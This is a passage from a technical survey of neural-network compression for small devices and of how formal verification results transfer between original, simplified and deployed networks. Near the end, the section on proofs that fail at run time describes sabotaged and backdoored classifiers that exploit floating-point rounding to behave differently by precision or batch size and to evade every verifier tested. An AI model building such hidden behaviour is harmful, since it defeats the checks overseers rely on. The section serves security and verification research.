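| Format | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 100,000 × 4 bytes | 400 kB |
| 8-bit | 100,000 × 1 byte | 100 kB |
| 1-bit | 100,000 × ⅛ byte | 12.5 kB |
| 90% pruned, zeros anywhere | 10,000 × (1 + 2) bytes | 30 kB |
| One weight kept in every 4 | 25,000 × (8 + 2) bits | 31 kB |
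| One weight kept in every 16 | 6,250 × (8 + 4) bits | 9 kB |
| Half of all channels removed | about 25,000 × 1 byte | 25 kB |

When the zeros can be anywhere, the device also has to store the position of each nonzero weight. A 16-bit position takes twice as much space as an 8-bit weight, so this format saves space only when more than two thirds of the weights are zero.

*Lightweight Software Kernels and Hardware Extensions for Efficient Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Daghero, Jahier Pagliari and colleagues, 2025) uses a regular pattern instead. The network keeps exactly one weight in each group of four and records its position in two bits. It can then store 25,000 weights in about the same space as 10,000 scattered ones.

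Removing whole channels doesn't require storing the positions of the remaining weights. If every layer loses half its channels, each weight matrix keeps about half its rows and half its columns, and so about a quarter of its weights.

### Why zeros may not save time

A processor is fastest when it reads numbers in order, because it can then load four 8-bit weights and four inputs together and multiply them in one instruction. To skip scattered zeros, it has to read the position of each nonzero weight, work out the address of the matching input and fetch that input individually.

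Daghero and colleagues count the instructions in the innermost loop of a convolutional layer. The unpruned layer uses 56 instructions to do 128 multiplications. Keeping one weight in four reduces the same work to 32 multiplications but raises the instruction count to 92. The pruned layer is faster only when it keeps one weight in eight (44 instructions) or one in 16 (22 instructions).

They found the same pattern in a complete network, an 8-bit classifier for small photographs in 100 classes, on a simulated eight-core microcontroller:

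| Weights kept in the pruned layers | Accuracy | Memory | Million clock cycles | With a special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.3% | 11.2 MB | 49.7 | – |
| 1 in 4 | 75.8% | 3.7 MB | 68.4 | 37.7 |
| 1 in 8 | 75.6% | 2.3 MB | 37.6 | 24.0 |
| 1 in 16 | 73.8% | 1.3 MB | 21.5 | 15.5 |

With only one weight in four kept, the network needed a third of the memory but took 38% longer to run. A special processor instruction can fetch the right input for each remaining weight in one step, but it makes the processor core 5% larger and needs slightly more memory to store the weights' positions.

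Reported speed-ups also depend on how well optimised the unpruned code is. *dCSR* (2021) describes a compact way to store the positions of the remaining weights. Daghero and colleagues report that, in a network with 90% of its weights removed, this method cut clock cycles by up to 41.7% compared with a standard library, but by only 6.7% compared with hand-optimised code for the unpruned network.

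The slowdown can be far worse on a graphics processor. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports a test in which a format with scattered non-zero weights cut a layer's weight memory by 54.5% but made the layer 37 times slower.

Very simple chips are an exception because they have no parallel instructions. *UnIT* (2025) describes a method for the MSP430 microcontroller that checks the weights and inputs as the network runs and skips individual multiplications. Networks using this method took 27% to 84% less time than networks pruned during training, with accuracy losses of 0.5% to 7%.

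Removing whole channels avoids the problem on any chip. It leaves an ordinary network with smaller layers, which runs on the usual fast routines and needs less working memory for its intermediate values. But it generally loses more accuracy than scattered pruning for the same number of weights removed, according to the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025). Channel pruning also suits verifiers that split cases. In Guidotti and colleagues' tests, these verifiers benefited more from the removal of neurons than from the removal of weights.

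Lower precision doesn't always save time either. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a language model in which each weight takes one of three values. The model used 498 MB of memory instead of 1,197 MB, but the time per token (a word or part of one) fell only from 9.52 to 9.41 milliseconds, because the software still used standard multiplication routines. In *Efficient EEG Seizure Detection* (2026), a network with 8-bit weights and 32-bit neuron outputs ran at 0.7 times the original's speed.

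A design with fewer operations can therefore be slower. *Does per-frame early exit pay?* (2026) compares networks that clean up speech on a microcontroller equipped with a neural accelerator. One network needed 21% more multiplications than another but ran 15% faster.

### Measurements on real chips

MLPerf Tiny, run by the MLCommons consortium, is the standard benchmark for networks on very small devices. Four participants submitted 70 results to the latest round, version 1.3, and 27 of those included power measurements (MLCommons, 2025). In the division for comparing hardware, participants may change a network's precision but may not prune it, so those results don't measure the effects of pruning.

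The chip maker STMicroelectronics has also timed 8-bit versions of the benchmark's networks. *STM32Cube.AI model performances* gives these figures for the STM32U575, a low-power chip running at 160 MHz. The page doesn't list accuracies, so the second column shows the minimum accuracy that MLCommons requires.

| Task | Required accuracy | Flash | Working memory | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
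| Recognise a spoken keyword | 90% | 67 kB | 24 kB | 45 ms | 1.1 mJ |
| Detect a person in a picture | 80% | 98 kB | 56 kB | 74 ms | 1.9 mJ |
| Classify a CIFAR-10 photograph | 85% | 129 kB | 49 kB | 116 ms | 2.9 mJ |
| Detect a faulty machine by sound | 0.85 (AUC) | 278 kB | 6 kB | 3.5 ms | 0.09 mJ |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a random faulty example a higher fault score than a random healthy one. The fault detector takes the most storage but the least time and energy, because it uses each weight about once per input, while the convolutional networks apply the same weights at many positions. A smaller file therefore does not necessarily mean longer battery life.

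A coin cell holding about 2,400 joules could power roughly 2.2 million keyword checks at 1.1 millijoules each. At one check per second, it would last 25 days if nothing else used power.

Changes outside the network can save as much as simplifying it. On the same chip, the photograph classifier took 116 milliseconds with STMicroelectronics' software and 251 with a general-purpose alternative. At a 3.3-volt supply, a more efficient voltage regulator cut the classifier's energy use from 6.9 to 3.3 millijoules. A neural accelerator can help even more. A full-size MobileNetV2 used 6 millijoules per image on a chip with one, while a much smaller version used 23 on a fast chip without one.

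Software also accounts for much of the success of MCUNet, a 2020 method that searches for a network to fit a given chip and generates code for that network alone. Le and colleagues list results for ImageNet photographs on a microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory:

| Image width | Accuracy | Working memory | Storage | Time | Time with general software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 pixels | 40.4% | 49 kB | 842 kB | 25 ms | 596 ms |
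| 96 pixels | 49.9% | 96 kB | 727 kB | 56 ms | 1,227 ms |
| 160 pixels | 60.3% | 215 kB | 830 kB | 280 ms | 6,463 ms |
| 160 pixels, larger network | 68.0% | 416 kB | 1,825 kB | 463 ms | Out of memory |

The largest version scores about three to five points below the 70.9% and 73.2% that Le and colleagues list for MobileNetV2 on more powerful accelerators.

Much smaller chips can also run a network, though not always efficiently. *Deep Microcompression* (2026) describes a pruned, low-precision classifier on the ATmega328P, a chip with 32 kB of flash and 2 kB of working memory. The classifier's weights take up 16 kB and its accuracy is 98.2%, but each answer takes 2.8 seconds and uses an estimated 308 millijoules, about 280 times the energy of a keyword check on the STM32U575.

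Killian (2026), in *AI developer runs 28.9-million-parameter model on $10 ESP32-S3 microcontroller*, reports a model with hundreds of times as many parameters as the benchmark's keyword network. The model fits on the device because a large table stays in 16 MB of flash instead of working memory.

Estimates can't replace a test on the actual board. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports that some networks chosen by estimates failed to meet their limits on the chip, and that the most efficient network on one board wasn't always the most efficient on another. Energy use also depends on how often the device wakes up. In the benchmark's new test, a chip listens to 20 minutes of noisy audio for 50 utterances of the word "Marvin". Syntiant (2025) says its specialised chip was busy only about 2% of the time, so such a device's battery life depends heavily on how much power it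 draws while idle.

### Language models on phones and laptops

Phones have thousands of times more memory than microcontrollers, and low precision lets them run language models. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on a flagship phone, and none ran out of memory. Of two 4-bit formats, one used less memory but was not meaningfully faster or more energy-efficient.

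Going below 4 bits can save all three if the software suits the format. *Ternix* (2026) gives these measurements for a laptop processor, from which the energy per token follows:

| Model | Weights | Peak memory | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternix-9B | Three values | 2.9 GB | 32.2 | 1.0 J |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mostly 4-bit | 11.6 GB | 9.8 | 2.7 J |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Mostly 4-bit | 4.4 GB | 23.9 | 1.1 J |

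Ternix-9B ran on its own software and the other two on a common alternative, so the number format may not explain the whole difference. It also beat two other distillation methods on seven benchmarks, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy it lost relative to the original model by using three-valued weights.

### Answers that change while accuracy doesn't

Most of these results use average accuracy to evaluate a compressed network, but a compressed network can be about as accurate as the original and still answer many inputs differently, as a student network can with its teacher. If both models are 95% accurate and never err on the same input, exactly one of them is right on 10% of inputs.

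*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts the answers that change ("flips") when a language model is compressed. Six ways of lowering precision changed accuracy by at most 2 points across seven benchmarks, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused a negligible number of flips. Pruning weights or dropping layers also made flips rise steadily while accuracy barely changed.

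Compression's gains and losses in correct answers can nearly cancel out, even though any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer may still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most probable options. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so compression changes them more often. In one 4-bit model, 5.0% of the correct answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. If the original had 600 of 1,000 questions right, compression would make 30 correct answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If half of those 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points, while more than 5% of answers would switch between right and wrong.

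Flips matter less if the product does exactly what the benchmark tests. But in open-ended conversation, models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals, according to both human inspection and a language model judge. On multi-step mathematics problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped.

Counting flips takes no more computation than measuring accuracy, since it only requires running both models on the same questions. Some answers also change without any compression, for example after a restart or when the software groups questions differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) therefore includes a measurement of this background rate, which should be subtracted from the total number of flips.

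Networks trained from different random seeds also disagree, so *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares groups of networks. An image counts as affected by pruning if the pruned networks' most common prediction differs from that of the unpruned networks. This test requires no labels, so engineers can run it on images from the field and look at what the affected ones have in common.

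Even a count of flipped answers misses changes in a model's scores that don't alter its answer. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied 4-bit models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures in *BEFORE THE FLIP*. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, but the scores could still shift towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one. This suggests that the compressed model may rely less on the picture. Comparing the scores with and without the real image reveals the shift.

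### Rare groups, confidence and unusual inputs

A loss of accuracy concentrated in a small group hardly affects the average. If a group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points. Giacobbe and colleagues found a similarly hidden effect of lower precision in their fairness check.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group tests for this, provided each group has enough examples. With 100 examples and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 30-point loss would be obvious but a 5-point loss could go unnoticed. Counting how many predictions change within the group after simplification is more sensitive, because it compares both models on the same examples.

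Compression can also change a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A device might pass a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. If compression raises the confidence on doubtful cases from 70% to 85% without changing any answers, accuracy stays the same but nobody reviews those cases. Engineers can detect this by grouping predictions by confidence and checking whether, for example, about 85% of those made with 85% confidence are correct.

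Finally, test data usually resemble the training data, while a device in use has to work with dirty lenses, poor light and cheap microphones. A compressed or distilled network may handle such inputs worse than the original, as Melis and colleagues' student network did with images altered to fool it. Simplification doesn't always have this effect. *UnIT* reports accuracy at least as good as that of retrained networks when the data came from a different source than the training data. Engineers can check for a loss by running both networks on the same recordings from the real sensor, including deliberately bad ones.

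## When does a proof about the simplified model hold for the original?

Whether a proof carries over depends on what is known about the difference between the two models. Let f be the original network and g the simpler model, and suppose that a verifier has settled a specification for g on a set of inputs. The table shows what follows for f:

| Relation on those inputs | If g meets the specification | If g violates it |
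|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence: f(x) = g(x) for every x | f meets it | f violates it at the same input |
| Residual bound: the outputs never differ by more than τ | f meets it if g does so with enough room to spare | f violates it if g does so by a wide enough margin |
| One-sided over-approximation: g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x | f stays below any upper limit that g respects | Unknown until someone runs f on the counterexample |
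| Agreement on samples | Nothing is proven about f | Unknown until someone runs f on the counterexample |

With exact equivalence or a residual bound, a proof about the original network f can also cover the compressed version g used in a product. With an over-approximation, an upper limit proved for f isn't guaranteed to hold for g, because g can exceed f.

### Removing neurons that provably do nothing

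Heuristic pruning changes a network's outputs by an unknown amount. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) instead removed only neurons that a verifier had shown to output zero for every allowed input. Such neurons don't need to have small weights. For example, if two neurons always have equal values and a third subtracts one from the other, the third always outputs zero, even if all the weights are 1 or −1.

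They tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each:

1. Run each network on 20,000 random inputs and rule out every neuron that is ever above zero. This left 1,069 candidates out of 13,500 neurons.
2. For each candidate, ask the verifier Marabou whether any input can activate it. The question involves only the layers up to that neuron.
3. Delete the neurons that no input can activate.

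With a limit of four hours per candidate, Marabou proved that 535 neurons were removable, found counterexamples for 15 and timed out on 519. The networks lost 4% of their hidden neurons on average, and one lost 29 of its 300 (about 10%). Even if all 519 neurons that timed out were removable, the average would be only about 8%.

The equivalence isn't quite exact. Marabou can't express "not zero", so Gokulanathan and colleagues checked whether each neuron could reach 0.01. A neuron that peaks at 0.005 would count as always zero, and deleting it could change the network's output slightly. Other thresholds gave almost the same list of neurons, which suggests that most of them are always zero, but the proof shows only that each one stays below 0.01.

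Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, also remove neurons that are always active. They call a ReLU phase-redundant if it is stable over all allowed inputs. The next layer can take over an always-active neuron's calculation. For example, if y = ReLU(2a + b) is always active, a later neuron that computes 3y + c can compute 6a + 3b + c directly.

On the ACAS Xu networks, this raised the share of removable neurons only from 4% to 4.2%, because few neurons stay in one state over the whole input space. Lahav and Katz therefore cut each of the five input ranges into eight parts, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes, and simplified a separate copy of one network for each box. On average, MILP bounds alone showed that 67.3% of the neurons in a box were phase-redundant. In a random sample of 50 boxes, the full method removed 82.5% of the neurons. In some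 boxes it removed every neuron, leaving a single affine function, while in one it removed only 58%.

About 12 percentage points of the 82.5% come from neurons whose removal can change the scores but provably never changes which advice the network selects. A proof about the simplified network's advice therefore holds for the original, but a proof about its scores may not.

A device that uses the sliced version first finds the right box and then runs a very small network. But it has to store all 32,768 networks, which together would have about 5,700 times as many neurons as the original if the sample is typical. Slicing is practical only for networks with few inputs, because even halving the range of each of 784 pixels would give about 10²³⁶ boxes.

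### How much margin a proof needs

When the outputs differ, the proof about g needs room to spare. A single upper limit needs a margin of τ, but local robustness compares two scores and needs twice as much. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, derive this rule as part of a method for special hardware that optimises over two-valued variables. They define the margin of f at x as the score of the correct class c minus the best other score:

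m_f(x) = f_c(x) − max f_k(x), taken over all k ≠ c.

The network predicts class c when the margin is positive. If no score differs by more than τ between the two models, the correct score in f is at least g_c(x) − τ, and every other score is at most g_k(x) + τ. Therefore

m_f(x) ≥ m_g(x) − 2τ.

If a verifier proves that the margin of g stays above 2τ for every permitted change to an image, f is locally robust there. If the margin of g falls to −2τ or below for some permitted change, f isn't robust. If the smallest margin of g is between these values, it doesn't determine whether f is robust. For example, if the proven margin is 0.9 and τ = 0.3, f has a margin of at least 0.3. If τ = 0.5, f's margin is only guaranteed to be at least −0.1, so f might not be robust.

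The rule allows for the worst case, in which simplification moves the two scores in opposite directions. If pruning raised every score by 0.5, τ would be 0.5 but no margin would change. Bounding the change in the margin directly avoids this overestimate.

A large τ can make a proof useless. When pruning reduced |x| to ReLU(x), τ was 1, so the residual bound only showed that |x| is at most 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic on the original. The constant 0.5 is a more useful replacement, even though it ignores the input. It differs from |x| by at most 0.5 on [−1, 1], so |x| is at most 1, which is within the required limit of 1.5.

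The constant 0 would also work, with τ = 1, but proving this value of τ requires finding the maximum of |x|, which is the original problem. Simplification helps only if the difference between the models is easier to bound than the original network.

The bound for the constant 0.5 comes from treating each neuron separately. Lahav and Katz show that the best straight-line replacement for a ReLU with input range [l, u] has a maximum error of −l·u/(2(u − l)). With l = −1 and u = 1, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 + ¼ and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 + ¼, each with an error of at most ¼. The two lines add up to 0.5, with a total error of at most 0.5.

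In a deep network, later weights can multiply the errors introduced by removing neurons. When Lahav and Katz allowed an error of 0.001 per neuron on the ACAS Xu networks, the share of removable neurons rose to 4.6%, and the bound on the output error was 2.64. Allowing 0.01 raised the share to 4.9% and the bound to 525. They note that these bounds are far from tight.

Li, Liu and colleagues give a general formula for pruned networks:

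τ ≤ Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ₊₁‖ · … · ‖W′_L‖ · ‖Wᵢ − W′ᵢ‖ · Hᵢ₋₁.

Here W′ᵢ contains the pruned weights of layer i, L is the number of layers and Hᵢ₋₁ is a limit on the size of the values entering layer i. The size ‖W‖ of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights. If four later layers each have size 10, an error of 0.001 in the first layer adds 10 to the bound. The paper's main experiments don't test the margin rule, so they don't show how often this τ is small enough to be useful.

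### Running both networks through one analysis

Analysing the two networks together gives a tighter bound on the difference between their outputs than analysing each one separately. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with f(x) = 2.1x and g(x) = 2x on [−1, 1]. Their separate ranges, [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], allow a difference of up to 4.1 because they ignore the fact that both functions receive the same input. Subtracting the formulas first gives 0.1x, so the true difference is at most 0.1.

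The same idea works layer by layer. Let h and h′ be the values that enter corresponding layers, and let δ = h − h′. Apart from any change in the biases, the difference after multiplying by the weights is

Wh − W′h′ = (W − W′)h + W′δ.

The first term is small if compression barely changed the weights, and the second passes on the difference from earlier layers. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign, so the difference between ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x) also stays within 0.1. Computing a separate range for each output would only limit the difference to 2.1.

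If the final bound is too loose, ReluDiff splits the input range and tries again. Paulsen and colleagues tested it on 842 claims about networks that avoid collisions or recognize digits or human activity. ReluDiff proved 745, while none of the existing tools they tried proved more than 413. Those tools also couldn't prove that a network equals itself. One ran for several hours without an answer, whereas ReluDiff needed less than a second.

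*QEBVerif* (2022) describes a sound and complete method for checking whether the quantisation error stays within given limits in networks that run with few-bit numbers. Its experiments also suggest that networks with larger quantisation errors may be less robust.

Joint analysis depends on matching neurons and similar weights. A distilled student usually has neither, even if it has the same layers as its teacher, so the first term in the formula wouldn't be small.

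In the worst case, proving that two ReLU networks stay within τ of each other is as hard as verifying a single network. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this also applies to checking whether two networks always choose the same class. Similar networks can be much easier to compare in practice. On pruned networks that classify particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider, the paper's tool, VeryDiff, had median speed-ups of over 300 times compared with α,β-CROWN.

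Joint analysis didn't help when Teuber and colleagues checked whether the two networks always choose the same class. Near a boundary between classes, the top two scores are almost equal, so a tiny difference between the networks can change which class is chosen. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original is confident, which is easier to prove. When the original is at least 95% confident, its top score leads every other by at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, so by the margin rule any τ below 1.47 guarantees the same class. VeryDiff proved over four times as many of these confidence-based specifications as α,β-CROWN.

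Parts of a proof about the original network may also be reusable. *MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that takes combinations of neuron states ruled out for the original and checks whether they are also impossible in the compressed network. This worked better after quantisation than after pruning, which disturbed the neuron states more. The method was slow overall, partly because it used a conventional linear programming solver.

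### Networks that can only overestimate

An upper limit proved for the simplified network g also holds for the original network f if g never outputs less than f, even if g isn't close to f everywhere. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds such a network by merging neurons.

One method first splits each hidden neuron into as many as four copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. Neurons can merge only if they match in both sign and direction. If two neurons have positive outgoing weights and raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights for each input and the sum of their outgoing weights.

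For example, take this network with inputs between 0 and 1:

f = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging all three neurons gives g = 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which is never smaller than f. Suppose the output must not exceed 10. The verifier finds that g reaches 12 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, but f is only 7 there, so the counterexample is spurious. Separating the first neuron again gives ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 2·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which never exceeds 9. This proves the limit for f using a network with two neurons instead of three.

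The general method repeats these steps:

1. Verify the merged network. If it meets the specification, so does the original.
2. Otherwise, run the original on the counterexample. If the original also violates the specification, stop.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, split a merged neuron whose value there differs strongly from that of the neurons it replaced, and start again.

The process always ends if the verifier does, because enough splits restore a network equivalent to the original.

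The merging rule requires inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of earlier ReLUs. Applying it directly to ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] would give 2·ReLU(x). At x = −1, this is 0, but the original is 1.

Elboher and colleagues compared Marabou with and without merging on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per question:

| | 90 questions about collision advice | 900 local robustness questions |
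|---|---|---|
| Settled without merging | 35 | 893 |
| Settled with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time without merging | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |

The times cover only questions settled with both versions. Merging made most robustness questions much faster to settle but left 88 more unsettled, so it probably makes sense to try the merged network briefly and then fall back on the original. For the questions about collision advice, the final answers came from networks averaging 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals. These networks were larger because the initial splitting can increase a network to about 1,200 neurons, but they were still easier to verify.

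An error in the merging program could make g smaller than f somewhere and invalidate the result. A proof that a separate program can check must therefore show both that g meets the specification and that g over-approximates f. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way to produce both parts.

### Guarantees for most inputs

Sometimes the two models differ by more than any useful τ on a few inputs, or no verifier can rule out such inputs. Random testing can then put an upper bound on how common they are. If 30,000 independent random inputs show no difference above τ, we can be 95% confident that the difference exceeds τ on fewer than 0.01% of inputs. Getting the same result on about 138,000 inputs would reduce the chance of error from 5% to one in a million. This method works for any pair of models, including a teacher and its student,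 but the bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs.

Some claims of equivalence are much weaker. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a statistical test of whether a pruned model's accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the original's across 12 datasets. A pruned model can pass such a test and still answer some inputs differently from the original.

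*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) calculates the probability instead of estimating it from samples. It analyses the two networks together, treating each pruned neuron as one that always outputs zero. This gives linear lower and upper bounds on the difference between their outputs. The method then calculates how often these bounds stay within τ, assuming that the inputs vary independently within known ranges.

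An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on their variance. In one example, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. For τ = 0.5, the probability that the difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5 is at least 13.9% by Hoeffding's inequality and at least 23.6% by Bernstein's. Both bounds are very cautious. The upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.56, so the probability is at least 77.8%. Such direct calculation is harder with many inputs.

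The largest test used a CIFAR-10 classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons and varied 30 randomly chosen pixels. The table shows the largest change to those pixels for which each method could guarantee a difference of at most τ:

| Pruned | τ | Every input | 99.99% of inputs, PROVEN | 99.99% of inputs, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
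| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Accepting exceptions on 0.01% of inputs increased the permitted change by 9% to 20%. A probability can also distinguish a compressed network that exceeds τ on 0.5% of inputs from one that exceeds it on 10%, whereas both would fail a worst-case check.

In exchange, the guarantee no longer covers every input, so it can't prove local robustness. An attacker can search for the exceptions, which needn't be isolated points. With 30 varying inputs, a box 74% as wide as the permitted region in every direction fills only about 0.01% of the region's volume. Real inputs may also fall among the exceptions more often than calculated, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Even if the calculated rate is correct, a controller that makes ten decisions a second could exceed τ about once every 17 minutes.

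## Does the proof hold for the code that runs on the device?

A residual bound relates two mathematical models, but neither is the code that runs on the device. Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, whereas a processor rounds after almost every operation. The errors are usually tiny, but a proof has to cover every allowed input, including those whose outputs only just meet the specification and could violate it after rounding.

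### How the order of additions changes a sum

Processors usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones just above that. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the processor rounds it to 2²⁴.

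Adding 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ takes three additions, and the exact answer is 2. A processor that works from left to right can get three different answers:

| Order | After each addition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, then 2 | 2 |
| 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴, then 0, then 1 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 2²⁴, then 2²⁴, then 0 | 0 |

A neuron adds up many products, and the order of addition depends on the software, the processor and even how many inputs the network handles at once. Rounding can make the sum depend on that order, so the same network can give different outputs on two devices.

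Rounding can also break a property that a formula has in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, its output always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. A verifier that assumes the function always rises, and so checks only the ends of a range, would miss such a drop.

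### Proofs that fail when the network runs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in small classifiers of digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They dimmed each image until a complete verifier could only just prove local robustness. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering the predicted class and nudged its pixels at random in steps of at most 0.0000002. In 82 of 320 combinations of image and software, the running network predicted a different class although the verifier had ruled this out. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

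Those images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested ordinary images, using a verifier that computes with exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. On three normally trained classifiers, false proofs occurred only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter. With 16-bit numbers, which small devices may use, the range was 0.0004 to 0.009. At the usual sizes of change, a search found no false proofs for any test image in 32-bit arithmetic, though it could have missed some.

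Sabotage makes the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and made the next layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000.3 rounds to 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. The altered classifier kept its accuracy of about 98%. The verifier reported proofs of robustness for 9,549 test images, and Murray's search refuted 24 of them. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, the search refuted 370 proofs, or 7.9%.

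Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently on different devices. One hidden neuron computes a sum like those in the table above, and the result switches a backdoor on or off. One digit classifier was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

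All eight verifiers tested missed the backdoor that responds to precision. Some of them allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This keeps the proof valid for the exact network, but it doesn't cover every order of addition. No step in the first row of the table needs rounding, so a verifier that adds in that order computes the range [2, 2], but a device that adds in the third row's order outputs 0.

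A common precaution against rounding errors is to prove robustness for slightly larger input changes than necessary. This helps with ordinary errors, but Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can make the errors as large as they like. Rounding is therefore a much smaller risk for a network that users trained themselves than for one from an untrusted source.

### When is a counterexample real?

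Rounding also complicates the check on counterexamples. Earlier rounds of the verifier competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. For example, the specification that |x| is at most 1 for every x in [−1, 1] is true, but with an input tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 would count as a counterexample. The organisers could therefore have accepted both a proof and a refutation of the same specification.

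In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and checked the output:

- If the output also violates the specification exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output only does so within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't count against another tool's proof.

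Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle cases very close to the limit. The reference program also rounds, so its output can differ from the exact output that most verifiers analyze. Standardizing the software makes the competition's verdicts reproducible, but borderline counterexamples may still appear or disappear on another machine.

### Avoiding or bounding the rounding

In integer arithmetic, the order of additions does not affect the result as long as no sum overflows. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 2 in any order. But networks that use only a few bits per number can be harder to verify than the originals. Binarised networks and logic circuits also avoid most floating-point rounding, though they are often considerably less accurate.

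Jia and Rinard suggest a compromise that keeps floating-point hardware. If every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of 0.1, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the processor's error stays below 0.005, rounding its answer to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. This works only for networks designed with weights and outputs restricted in this way.

Alternatively, the verifier can include a bound on the rounding. The verifier that Murray tested compares the margin m(x) between the predicted class and another class with the most that this margin can fall. If L is the margin's Lipschitz constant, the test is m(x) > L·ε. Murray's replacement requires

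m(x) > L·ε + E,

where E limits the total effect of rounding at x and at every input within ε of it. With m(x) = 0.5, L = 1.5 and ε = 0.3, the original test passes because 0.5 exceeds 0.45. If E is 0.1, the new test fails. A larger L can't replace E, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure its rounding errors and tighten E.

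| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST-Balanced) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

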